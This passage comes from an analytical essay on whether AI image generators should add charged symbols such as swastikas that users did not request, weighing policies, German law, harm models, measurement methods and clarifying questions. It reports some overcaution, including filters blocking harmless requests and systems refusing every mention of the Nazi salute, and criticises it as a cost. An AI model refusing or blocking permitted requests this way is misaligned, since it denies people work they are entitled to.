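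In another chapter of the 2026 collection, the historian Jana Keck would accept the invisibility, at least in generated pictures. Keck advises museums and memorials not to use diffusion models such as Midjourney for any Holocaust-related images. These models repeatedly draw women as implausibly young and conventionally attractive, and children may not realise that the images are invented. Keck suggests commissioning artists who work from testimony and research instead. A museum that follows this advice can still show the Holocaust through photographs, documents and drawings, but a pupil who uses only a chatbot may see none of them.

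### What the published rules allow

OpenAI's 2025 rules allow hateful symbols in "a critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as the picture doesn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Users who may be under 18 get stricter protection against extremist content. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended this approach in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that a complete ban on swastikas could "erase meaningful conversations", and that developers tend to overlook the harm of preventing people from making pictures.

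Google's rules are less specific. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates hatred or violent extremism but doesn't mention symbols. Google "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. 9to5Google reported that the mention of exceptions was new but enforcement had not changed. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* add that context matters but don't explain how the app should treat a swastika.

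German law is stricter than either company. Section 86a of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to distribute or publicly use the symbols of Nazi and certain other banned organisations, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The ban covers flags, badges, uniforms, slogans and greetings. The exceptions include art, science, research, teaching, civic education and reporting on current or historical events. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people may display a swastika in a way that makes their opposition to Nazism obvious, for example by crossing it out.

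Whether a picture is legal depends on how someone uses it, which is information the generator usually doesn't have. A publisher can print a picture of a German soldier with the correct emblem in a school history book. If a bar puts the same file on a poster for a themed party, it may be committing a crime.

OpenAI's rule is incomplete too, because it doesn't settle whether the model should add an emblem that the user never mentioned. It permits the emblem in response to a plain request for a German soldier, since that request is neutral. OpenAI wants the model to "reflect relevant context" when it fills in unspecified details, but someone still has to decide what the context requires.

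### The case for leaving charged symbols out

The argument for leaving out charged symbols unless a user asks for them has three premises:

1. The user did not ask for the symbol.
2. An unwanted symbol does more harm than a missing one.
3. A user who wants the symbol can easily ask again.

The first premise, that the user didn't ask for the charged detail, is weak by itself because people leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks for a soldier may not mention his boots, and anyone who asks for a Nazi rally has asked for swastikas by implication. A defender can reply that boots don't turn a picture of a soldier into a picture about Nazism. That is true, but it is an argument about harm.

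The claim about uneven harm is more persuasive. An unexpected swastika on a birthday card could humiliate the sender and frighten the recipient, while a missing one usually costs a few seconds. This can be put as a simple calculation. Let q be the chance that the picture needs the symbol, H the harm of an unwanted symbol and M the harm of a missing one. Leaving it out does less expected harm when

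q × M < (1 − q) × H, or equivalently q < H / (H + M).

If adding an unwanted symbol is ten times as harmful as omitting a needed one, the model should leave the symbol out unless the chance that it is needed is above about 91 per cent.

However, M is small only if somebody notices the omission. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the harm of having to ask again is 1, that of an unnoticed falsehood is 20 and that of an unwanted symbol is 10. If users notice a missing symbol 30 per cent of the time, the average harm of a missing one is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.3, and the threshold falls from 91 to 41 per cent. A historian will notice the bare tunic, but a ten-year-old won't, and neither will a company that generates 500 worksheets overnight without looking at them.

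Asking again also has to work. Someone who asked Bing for Julius Caesar a second time would have been blocked again, and couldn't have learned from a fixed apology that "Caesar" alone would succeed. A developer who relies on users asking again therefore needs a tool that reliably draws the symbol on request.

### The case for including them

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Leaving the symbol out misleads people.
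2. Sanitised pictures help those who deny or play down Nazi crimes.
3. Users expect a historical picture to be true.

Leaving out a charged detail clearly misleads when it makes the picture false, as with the plain red banners at Nuremberg. But a single picture of a soldier in an overcoat with no visible emblem misleads nobody. A whole set of such pictures would mislead, but the set can be varied without putting a swastika in every picture.

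The claim about denial has some historical support. After the Second World War, many Germans claimed that the army had fought honourably and had little to do with Nazi crimes, a myth that historians have refuted. Thousands of pictures of German soldiers without the regime's emblem would fit that myth.

But realistic fakes can help deniers too. Keck cites an open letter of January 2026 in which a network of digital historians warned that AI-generated pictures about National Socialism distort history and erode trust in authentic documents. Even if a generated picture of a camp is accurate in every detail, no camera recorded the scene, and anyone who exposes the picture as a fake can use it to cast doubt on real photographs. The concern about denial is therefore a stronger reason for keeping authentic photographs easy to find than for generating more swastikas.

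Whether users want historical accuracy depends on what they are doing. Somebody who asks a chatbot what happened at Babyn Yar wants the truth, while somebody designing a board game may want a villain in an imaginary uniform. OpenAI expects its model to follow explicit instructions about people's appearance even when the result is historically inaccurate. A model that assumes every user wants accuracy will sometimes be wrong, but wrongly assuming they want fiction is worse, because a pupil will have more trouble detecting a false badge than a game designer will have removing an accurate one.

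Researchers may need a model's offensive output. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The developers argue that suppressing such output would make the models less useful for studying the period, but they advise against offering the models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation.

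### Where the two arguments lead

The case for leaving details out is stronger when they are optional. A scene set on a Berlin side street in February 1936 can be accurate without a flag, so leaving it out misleads nobody, and a user who wants a flag can ask for one. The same is true of a moral comment at the end of a factual answer.

The case for including required details is stronger. A request for a wide view of the 1936 rally implies swastikas, and a pupil may not notice that a picture without them is false. If a company won't draw swastikas for schools, it should refuse openly, or offer a different view, such as a close-up of one spectator, and explain the change. A written answer about Babyn Yar needs to identify the killers and the victims, but it can leave out a graphic description of the bodies.

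The two sides disagree about how often typical details, such as the emblem on the German soldier's tunic, should appear. Someone who worries mainly about offence would often put him in an overcoat or show him from behind, while someone who worries mainly about a sanitised past would want the front of the tunic to appear regularly. Both can accept any single accurate picture, and neither the companies' rules nor German law sets a figure for how often the emblem should be shown.

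## How to measure charged details nobody asked for

To judge whether an image generator draws too many swastikas, people need to know how many it draws and how many would be reasonable. No published test seems to provide both numbers for historical prompts. Most tests check only that a picture contains what the user asked for, so an extra swastika doesn't lower the score.

### Attribute hallucination

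The 2025 position paper *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* proposes also looking at what a generator adds. When a prompt mentions an object without describing it, and the picture gives that object an attribute the prompt doesn't imply, the paper calls this an *attribute hallucination*. One example is a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white. The paper also defines object hallucinations, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples", and relation hallucinations, such as a leash joining "a man and a dog". A swastika flag behind the soldier would be an object hallucination, while a badge on his tunic could be either an object or an attribute.

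Other researchers use the term differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) defines an attribute-level hallucination as a detail that the prompt specified and the generator got wrong, such as a triangular clock where the prompt asked for an oval one. By that definition, the soldier's swastika isn't a hallucination, because the prompt didn't mention insignia.

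The 2025 definition covers the swastika, but also every other detail that a picture has to fill in, such as the soldier's boots. The paper's examples avoid this problem by describing what a model does "consistently" or "always", but its formal definition applies to a single picture and has no scale of seriousness. Counting the additions would therefore be misleading, because a busy street scene with forty harmless additions would score worse than a plain portrait with ten, even if one of the ten was an SS badge.

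GRADE's entropy score has a different limitation. It can't distinguish a generator that puts a swastika in every picture from one that never draws any, because both would score 0.

Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, come closer by comparing the picture with the prompt. *ART* (2024) and other work has shown that harmless prompts can yield unsafe images, and Hao and colleagues wanted to detect such cases automatically. They give the prompt and the picture a harm score each, and count harm as amplified when

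H(picture) > H(prompt) + τ,

where τ is a margin that the developer chooses. They tried three versions on 1,125 prompts and pictures that people had labelled. The simplest sorts both scores into five bands and raises an alarm if the picture lands in a higher band than the prompt. For sexual content, it found 95 per cent of the cases, and 91 per cent of its alarms were right. For violence, those figures were only 55 and 71 per cent.

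Another version flags a picture when its harm score is above about 95 per cent of the scores for similarly harmful prompts. This finds unusual pictures but could hide a general problem. If a developer recalculated the threshold for each generator, the test would flag roughly 5 per cent of the pictures however bad the generator was.

Hao and colleagues didn't test extremist symbols, and their formula can't account for historical accuracy. The soldier prompt is harmless, but an accurate eagle and swastika might well get a high harm score, so a correct uniform could be counted as amplification.

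### Counting charged details

A better measure would count only charged details and compare the count with the number one could reasonably expect. The following version is original and unpublished, and nobody has tried it on a real generator.

1. Generate many pictures from one prompt and list the details in each.
2. Remove the details that the prompt states or implies.
3. Mark the charged details among those that remain.
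4. Calculate the share of pictures with at least one marked detail. This is the model rate.
5. Choose a *reference rate*, the share that would be reasonable for this prompt, and calculate

escalation score = log₂(model rate / reference rate).

A score of 0 means the two rates are equal. Each doubling of their ratio adds 1 to the score and each halving subtracts 1, so the score is measured in bits.

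A language model can draft a list of details that might appear and turn each one into a question, as in the anachronism test in *Synthetic History*. Somebody should also look through a sample of the pictures for details that aren't on the list.

Deciding what a prompt implies takes judgement. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has a helpful rule for the reverse task, checking text that describes a picture. Its annotators mark any statement that is more specific than the picture supports. Calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a mistake, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. By the same rule, the prompt "a Nazi party rally" supports swastikas, while "a soldier" doesn't support any particular army's emblem. "A German soldier in the 1940s" makes an emblem likely, but an overcoat could hide it, so the emblem still counts as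 a detail nobody asked for.

Marking charged details requires a written guide, which could be based on lists that several organisations publish. The ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, includes in its database the Jera rune, which white supremacists have adopted, and Moon Man, a figure they took from 1980s McDonald's commercials. The *Global Extremist Symbols Database* warns that some of its entries, including the swastika and many runes, have older religious or cultural uses. The Simon Wiesenthal Center's *Symbol Reference Guide* advises readers to compare a symbol's exact form and the surrounding evidence before assigning it a meaning. The guide for a test should therefore list the shapes and say which surroundings make each one count as charged.

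Suppose a developer generates 200 pictures of "a German soldier in the 1940s" and finds an extremist symbol in 38 of them. The model rate is 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval, which expresses the uncertainty in a proportion, of 14.2 to 25.0 per cent. If the reference rate is 5 per cent, the generator shows such symbols at 3.8 times that rate, and the escalation score is log₂ 3.8, or 1.9 bits. The ends of the interval give scores of 1.5 and 2.3 bits, so sampling chance can't explain the excess.

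That interval assumes 200 independent pictures from one prompt. If the developer used ten prompts with 20 pictures each, pictures from the same prompt would tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 200 pictures would give only as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 10 to 33 per cent.

The score can also exaggerate small differences. A generator that shows a symbol in 0.2 per cent of pictures, against a reference of 0.05 per cent, scores 2 bits, slightly more than the generator in the example. But it adds only one unwanted symbol in every 667 pictures, while the other adds one in every seven. The generator's rate and the reference rate should therefore always appear beside the score.

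If none of the 200 pictures contains a symbol, the score is undefined, because zero has no logarithm. The upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.9 per cent, so the developer can instead report an upper bound of −1.4 bits.

A single rate for all charged details would count a small collar badge the same as a concentration camp fence. Weighting details by seriousness would be hard to defend, because there is no clear basis for choosing the weights. Separate rates for symbols, people, events and slogans would be more informative.

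### Too often compared with what?

The reference rate of 5 per cent was invented, and a different rate could reverse the conclusion. Here are three ways to set a reference rate for the same 38 pictures, again with invented figures.

| Source of the reference | Reference rate | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel of teachers says how often it would expect a symbol | 5% | +1.9 bits | far too many |
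| 50 illustrators draw the same brief, and 10 include a symbol | 20% | −0.1 bits | about as many as people draw |
| Historians estimate how often the emblem was visible | 60% | −1.7 bits | far too few |

Even for a factual subject, comparing generated pictures with the historical record measures whether they represent the period, which is different from whether the generator added something the request didn't call for. The comparison also needs historical data. Hao and colleagues mention earlier research that compared generated pictures of people with US labour statistics, but no such statistics exist for how often a soldier's emblem was visible.

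A panel's expectations show how surprised users would be to see a detail such as a swastika. But the answer depends on who is on the panel, and a group of military re-enactors might expect the emblem in most pictures. It also depends on whether panelists are asked what they expect or what they want. People may expect a swastika because they have seen so many in films, and still not want one on a worksheet.

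Illustrators are probably the best reference for escalation because, like the generator, they work from a short brief and have to decide what the man is wearing. If they draw the emblem as often as the generator does, it is hard to say that the generator escalated the request. But their rate may depend on where they work. An illustrator in Berlin may avoid swastikas for legal reasons, while one who works for a wargames publisher may draw them routinely. Illustrators are also expensive, and small groups give imprecise rates. A rate of 10 out of 50, for example, has a Wilson interval of 11 to 33 per cent, which is wider than the interval for the generator.

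A developer who can use only one reference should at least name it next to the score, as in "1.9 bits above what a panel of teachers expected." Without the reference, "1.9 bits too high" isn't a meaningful result.

### A prompt ladder

Testing a single prompt shows how often a charged detail appears but not which words led to it. A *prompt ladder* starts with a bare prompt, adds one cue at a time, and generates the same number of pictures for each version. The figures in this example are invented.

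| Prompt | Pictures with a symbol, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "a soldier" | 0 | 0% |
| "a soldier in the 1940s" | 2 | 1% |
| "a German soldier" | 6 | 3% |
| "a German soldier in the 1940s" | 38 | 19% |
| "a German soldier in the 1940s playing cards" | 12 | 6% |

Neither "German" nor "1940s" has much effect without the other, so the apparent effect of each word depends on the order in which the developer adds them. "German" seems to add 18 percentage points if the date comes first, while "1940s" seems to add 16 if the nationality comes first. It is therefore better to test every combination of cues than to add them in a single order. With 200 pictures per prompt, the difference between 1 and 3 per cent is also too small to distinguish from chance.

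The last prompt shows that a cue can lower the rate, perhaps because the cards and the table take up space that a close view of the uniform would otherwise fill. To check that the longer prompt isn't the cause, the developer could add a cue that should make no difference, such as "tall".

Hao and colleagues ran a small version of this test. The prompt "black gay man" had produced a picture of a shirtless man, so they changed one word at a time and kept the same starting noise. Changing the word for race left the pictures about as sexualised, but changing the word for sexual orientation made them much less so. They also used maps that link words to parts of a picture. For "Person venting frustration", the maps linked a splatter of blood mainly to "frustration". The maps didn't explain why the man was shirtless, so changing the words was more informative in that case.

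Each prompt on the ladder needs its own reference rate from illustrators. If illustrators include Nazi symbols in none of their pictures of "a soldier" but in 20 per cent of their pictures of "a German soldier in the 1940s", a similar jump in the generator's rate is a sensible response to the prompt. It is worrying if the generator's rate jumps one or two cues before the illustrators' rate does. A prompt at the top of the ladder, such as "a Nazi party rally in 1936", implies swastikas, so they don't count as unrequested details there.

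### Can a program spot the symbols?

Automatic detectors can save people from checking thousands of images by hand, but the share they catch varies widely. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied hate symbols hidden in optical illusions. For comparison, they also tested 39 images that showed the symbols openly, including swastikas and Confederate flags. Among six moderation tools, the share of these images flagged ranged from 3 per cent (OpenAI's Omni) to 85 per cent (Q16, an open tool). Among nine general models that can read images, CogVLM-2 flagged 18 per cent and Gemini 2 flagged 90 per cent.

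GPT-4o flagged all 39 images, but this result was guaranteed because the set excluded images that GPT-4o had classified as not hateful. The test included no harmless images, so a program that flagged every image would have scored 100 per cent. A symbol that fills the frame is also much easier to detect than a badge on a distant soldier.

These models are old, and current ones may recognise a plain swastika almost every time. But the low scores may come from the wording of the question rather than a failure to recognise the symbol. Qu and colleagues asked the general models whether an image contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content. A model could recognise the emblem on a museum tunic, correctly judge that the picture isn't hateful, and answer "no". A developer who wants to count swastikas would do better to ask whether the picture contains one.

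*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a larger test from October 2026, shows how misleading a count from the wrong tool can be. People labelled 1,500 generated pictures and found hate speech, which in this study included hateful symbols, in about 16 per cent of them. The researchers then ran three moderation tools on the same pictures. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

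| Tool | Hateful pictures it found | Flags that were correct | Share of all pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.3% | 3.5% | about 20% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 6.8% | 100% | about 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 56.0% | 22.4% | about 41% |

OpenAI's tool flagged roughly the right number of pictures, but nearly all were the wrong ones. It has no specific category for hateful pictures, so the researchers counted any flag, and many of the pictures contained gore or nudity. A developer who looked only at the total could easily have concluded that the tool worked.

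If a detector makes known errors, the developer can correct for them. Let s be the share of real symbols that the detector finds and f the share of symbol-free pictures in which it wrongly reports one. Then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of the pictures that contain a symbol and 2 per cent of those that don't. If it flags 19 per cent of all the pictures, the true rate is about 22 per cent. If it flags 3 per cent, the true rate is only 1.3 per cent, and about two-thirds of the flagged pictures contain no symbol. Measuring rare symbols therefore requires a detector with very few false alarms, or a person who checks every flagged picture.

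The values of s and f have to come from pictures like the ones in the test, because a detector's errors depend on its learned associations. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo and found that leading models couldn't recognise the change. Across seven kinds of image, the models counted correctly 17 per cent of the time. Removing the background raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, apparently because familiar surroundings had prompted the usual answer.

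Generators often garble small insignia. A model that associates German uniforms with swastikas could report one where the generator drew a meaningless squiggle, which would inflate the measured rate for the prompts that matter most. Cropping the badge and asking the model about it separately might help, though Vo and colleagues didn't test uniforms.

Charged details are no easier to detect in written output. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on the coded vocabulary of two extremist platforms and found that general-purpose models couldn't consistently detect or decode it. Specialised prompts and training on the right material helped considerably. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked for hateful memes in six languages and found that translating the captions first made detection worse. A slogan such as *Jedem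 das Seine* would lose its connection with Buchenwald in English.

### Do people agree on what is charged?

Detectors are usually judged against human labels, but people disagree about those labels. In the October 2026 test, agreement between annotators was 0.61 for hate speech and 0.85 for violence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One picture that divided them showed a rally with British flags. All eight annotators were Greek, so these scores don't show whether Germans or Indians would have agreed with them.

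*Multi3Hate* (2024) had people in five countries judge whether the same 300 memes were hateful. On average, any two countries agreed on 74 per cent of the memes, but the United States and India agreed on only 67 per cent. The models in the study matched the American judgements more often than those of any other country. A developer who uses such a model to judge pictures may therefore be measuring what Americans find hateful, even when the pictures are meant for people in Delhi.

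For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to rate the harm in 1,000 generated pictures. Agreement between raters was only 0.24. Much of the disagreement probably arose because the researchers deliberately favoured pictures that had divided trained raters. The differences between groups were modest. When a woman and a man rated the same kind of picture, the woman gave the higher score with a probability of 0.55. A Black rater scored higher than a white rater with a probability of 0.57.

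Some of this disagreement should disappear if the test asks separately whether a picture contains a swastika and whether the swastika is charged. People from different countries should agree on the first question, which is mostly a matter of looking, but the answer to the second depends on the audience. Suppose 40 of 200 pictures of "a doorway decorated for a festival" contain a swastika, and that German raters find 30 of these disturbing (15 per cent of all the pictures) while Indian raters find none disturbing. It is better to report both rates, because their average of 7.5 per cent would describe neither audience.

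### Refusals and missing emblems

A generator can get a lower rate by producing fewer pictures. Suppose the developer from the earlier example adds a filter to the same generator and makes the same 200 requests. The filter blocks 28 of the 38 pictures with a symbol and 52 harmless ones. That leaves 120 pictures, 10 of which have a symbol.

The rate among delivered pictures is now 8.3 per cent, down from 19. As a share of all requests, it is 5 per cent, which matches the panel's reference and gives a score of 0. But the generator still fills in details the same way as before, and 52 people whose pictures were harmless did not receive them.

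An outside researcher who can't see the blocked pictures can't work out the generator's original rate. It would be 5 per cent if none of the 80 blocked pictures had a symbol and 45 per cent if all of them did. The researcher should report this range and the share of requests that were blocked.

Refusals can lead researchers to drop a subject before a study starts. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) tests how AI systems handle 25 gestures that are offensive in some cultures, but it leaves out the Nazi salute because the systems rejected every mention of it in preliminary tests. A test that includes only prompts that systems accept would make the most cautious systems look better than they are.

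A generator can also improve its escalation score by leaving out symbols that belong in the picture. A developer can detect this by counting missing required details in the same pictures. Suppose that 60 pictures in the original set of 200 soldiers clearly show the front of a wartime field tunic, and that 30 of those have the correct emblem. The other 30 lack a required detail. The 38 symbols counted in the set are then the 30 correct emblems and eight false red party armbands on men in overcoats.

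Correcting every uniform would mean removing the eight armbands and adding 30 emblems. This would make the pictures more accurate, but it would also raise the model rate from 19 to 30 per cent and worsen the score against the teachers' reference from 1.9 to 2.6 bits.

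## Asking, stating an assumption or staying general

The prompt "a German soldier in the 1940s" doesn't specify whether the user wants to see the emblem on his uniform, but a model has several alternatives to guessing silently.

| Response | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | a question about the picture's purpose, then a picture | it takes the user's time |
| Guess and say so | a soldier in an overcoat, with a note that the coat hides his insignia | it only helps if the user reads the note |
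| Offer several versions | pictures with and without a visible emblem | users who didn't want the emblem see it anyway |
| Stay general | a soldier without distinctive features | the uniform may be false |

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model's guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking. The model should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's guess is right 90 per cent of the time and that asking a question does the user 0.5 units of harm. If a wrong guess does 1 unit of harm, guessing does 0.1 units on average, so the model should guess. If a wrong guess does 10 units, as it might with a charged detail, guessing does 1 unit on average, so the model should ask. The model is equally unsure in both cases, but asking becomes the better choice once the harm from a wrong guess, L, exceeds 5.

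This rule is a simple case of a more general formula. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question a after a conversation h as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h),

where o is the user's answer, y is the output, U(y) is how much the user values that output, and E is an average over what the model doesn't know. The formula takes the expected value of the best output after hearing the answer and subtracts the expected value of the best output now. If the answer always settles the detail, the difference is (1 − p) × L. If only 40 per cent of users give a usable answer, the benefit in the example falls from 1 to 0.4, and the model should guess after all.

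Pranav and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a family having breakfast. A model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The same comparison for the soldier might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Open detail | Chance the guess is right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask, if a question costs 0.5? |
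|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | no |
| Year | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | no |
| Photograph or painting | 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 | no |
| Visible emblem | 0.9 | 10 | 1.00 | yes |

The emblem is the only detail worth asking about, but it is also the one the model is most confident about. A model that asks whenever it is unsure would ask about hair instead. Asking what the picture is for might work better than asking about the emblem, because the answer could settle both the emblem and the style.

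The loss also depends on which guess the model makes, because an overcoat that covers the tunic is easier to notice than a missing emblem. Suppose the user has a 30 per cent chance of needing the emblem, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1 if the user notices it and 20 if not. The overcoat then has an expected loss of 0.3, which is too low to justify a question, while a tunic without the emblem has an expected loss of up to 6. So a model can sometimes avoid asking by choosing a guess that does little harm if wrong.

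Asking causes a much longer delay when nobody is there to answer. If a company generates 500 worksheets overnight, a question at midnight could hold up the job until morning. But a wrong guess about the emblem could spoil all 500, so the expected loss might be 500 times as high as for a single worksheet. It is therefore best to ask before the job starts.

### Models usually guess

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable answer. They call these 575 ambiguous, though many, such as "Who was the president?", are really underspecified.

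When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically did so more than 95 per cent of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask, from Anthropic's Claude family, included a clarifying question in only about 5 per cent of their responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

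Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. The evidence that models recognise it is weaker than it looks, because most also called many clear questions ambiguous. Without the passages, some classified fewer than 40 per cent of the clear questions correctly. A program that randomly called 70 per cent of questions ambiguous would classify 70 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 30 per cent of the clear ones correctly. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification, and the models are old, with the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation.

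The ten models were also better at noticing some kinds of gap than others. Compared with human annotators, they more often attributed ambiguity to several people or things sharing a name, and much less often to the question's scope being unclear. The soldier prompt contains no shared name, so its gap is the kind they tended to overlook.

The October 2026 study *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* first looked at how three junior researchers reworded questions after getting an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked, most often about its scope, such as a place or period. The study then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests. The table shows how three research agents responded when the study removed as much of this information as possible.

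| Agent | Test | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
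| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often when prompts left out more information. On ResearchQA, it asked 1.7 per cent of the time when only the scope was missing and 18.1 per cent when everything was.

Removing as much information as possible lowered the agents' scores on ResearchQA by 60 to 65 per cent. The sources they cited supported their claims about as well as before, but the answers often addressed a different question. Similarly, a picture of a soldier can be accurate without being the one the user needed.

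Stating an assumption did not reliably improve answers. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. In one example, the name of a particular fungus was replaced with "a fungus" in a question about the nets it uses to trap prey. The agent said it took the question to cover two kinds of structure, but its score still fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

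That doesn't mean stating assumptions makes answers worse. The paper suggests that agents may overlook gaps that are easy to fill correctly, and state assumptions mainly when the question is hard to interpret. The test also scored only the first answer, so it could not measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can read it and correct it.

### What a search can't find out

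A model could search the web for the missing information instead of asking the user. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, tested this with 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. In a typical one, a user asks "How do I remove this?" about part of a ceiling hook. The researchers also wrote a version of each question that states the missing information.

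GPT-5 scored 48.0 per cent on the original questions. Web search added 7.6 points, while rewriting the questions more clearly added 9.6 points without any search. The smaller GPT-5-Nano rose from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent with the clearer questions. The comparison favours the rewritten questions, because the language model that rewrote them had web access and could add facts such as the name of a video game. Human checkers then corrected its mistakes. Part of the improvement therefore comes from research done during the rewriting.

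In the soldier example, a model can search for where the army put its emblem, but the search won't show whether the picture is for a museum panel or a birthday card.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Pranav and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about missing details before an image generator draws anything. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs and removed 1 to 15 details from each. The model received a short request based on the remaining details and could ask questions. A second language model, acting as the user, had the full description but revealed only what the first model asked about.

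After the questions, Qwen3-8B wrote a final description for the image generator, and a third model checked what share of the hidden details the description contained. This share was the training reward. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent respectively, so the training improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

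The researchers then tested both versions on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a target picture, wrote a prompt for it and answered questions until they wanted to stop. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, against 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The pictures also ended up slightly closer to the targets, with similarity improving by 0.016 instead of 0.0085 on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

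The trained model asked fewer questions, but participants did not have less to read because its questions were about 21 words longer. They also wrote longer answers. Pranav and colleagues think participants may have stopped earlier because they had already communicated what mattered. They might also have stopped because the questions were tiring, but the study did not measure how much effort participants felt they were making.

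The study shows that a model can learn what to ask, but gives less evidence about when to ask. In the test with people, both versions kept asking until the participant stopped them. When the researchers let the trained models decide when to stop in simulated conversations, the models tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points fewer details. The human participants also had a target picture in front of them, while someone who types "a German soldier in the 1940s" may not have thought about insignia.

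The training reward also counts every hidden detail equally. If ten details are missing and one is the soldier's emblem, a model that fails to ask about the emblem loses 10 per cent of the reward. The framework allows weights, so a developer could give the emblem a weight of 1 and the other nine details 0.1 each. A model that missed the emblem would then lose 53 per cent. Pranav and colleagues tried weights, which hardly affected their results, but they based them on how much each detail contributes to the picture rather than how much harm a mistake could do.

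A question about a charged detail also needs careful wording. "Do you want a swastika?" would be odd to ask a child doing homework. "Should his insignia be visible?" sounds better, but someone who doesn't know what the insignia looked like could say yes and be shocked by the result. Asking what the picture is for avoids both problems, though the model then has to work out what that purpose requires.

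### Several pictures at once

Offering several versions saves the user from answering a question, as long as the versions really differ. If a generator shows the emblem in 36 per cent of its pictures, four independent pictures will include at least one with the emblem and one without it 82 per cent of the time. If it shows the emblem in 95 per cent of its pictures, that figure falls to 19 per cent. The stronger the default, the less a user gains from extra random pictures, so a developer would have to prompt the generator explicitly for both versions.

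Showing a set of pictures also exposes every user to the charged detail. A service for schools could avoid this by first showing the soldier in an overcoat, with a note that it can also draw the uniform with its historical insignia. This takes little of the user's time, and users see a swastika only if they choose to.

### Making a picture generic

Research on copyright offers a way to keep a picture's subject while removing its distinctive features. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, define the originality of a picture c for a prompt x as

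Originality(c | x) = E[ d(c, y) ],

the average distance d between c and the pictures y that the prompt normally produces. Mickey Mouse scores high for the prompt "a mouse" because he looks unlike most mice. *Genericization* means generating a batch of pictures and keeping the one with the lowest score, which is the most typical of the batch.

This fails if the prompt names Mickey Mouse, since he would then be typical. Chiba-Okabe and Su therefore combine genericization with prompt rewriting in a method called PREGen:

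1. A language model rewrites the prompt to remove references to the character.
2. It writes 20 variations of the rewritten prompt.
3. The generator draws a picture for each, with the character's name and five associated keywords as a negative prompt.
4. A program compares the 20 pictures, keeps the most typical one and discards the rest.

PREGen was tested on the same 50 characters that He and colleagues used. The table shows how many of them a detector recognised, averaged over three runs.

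| Generator | Prompt | No remedy | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α | name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SDXL | name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
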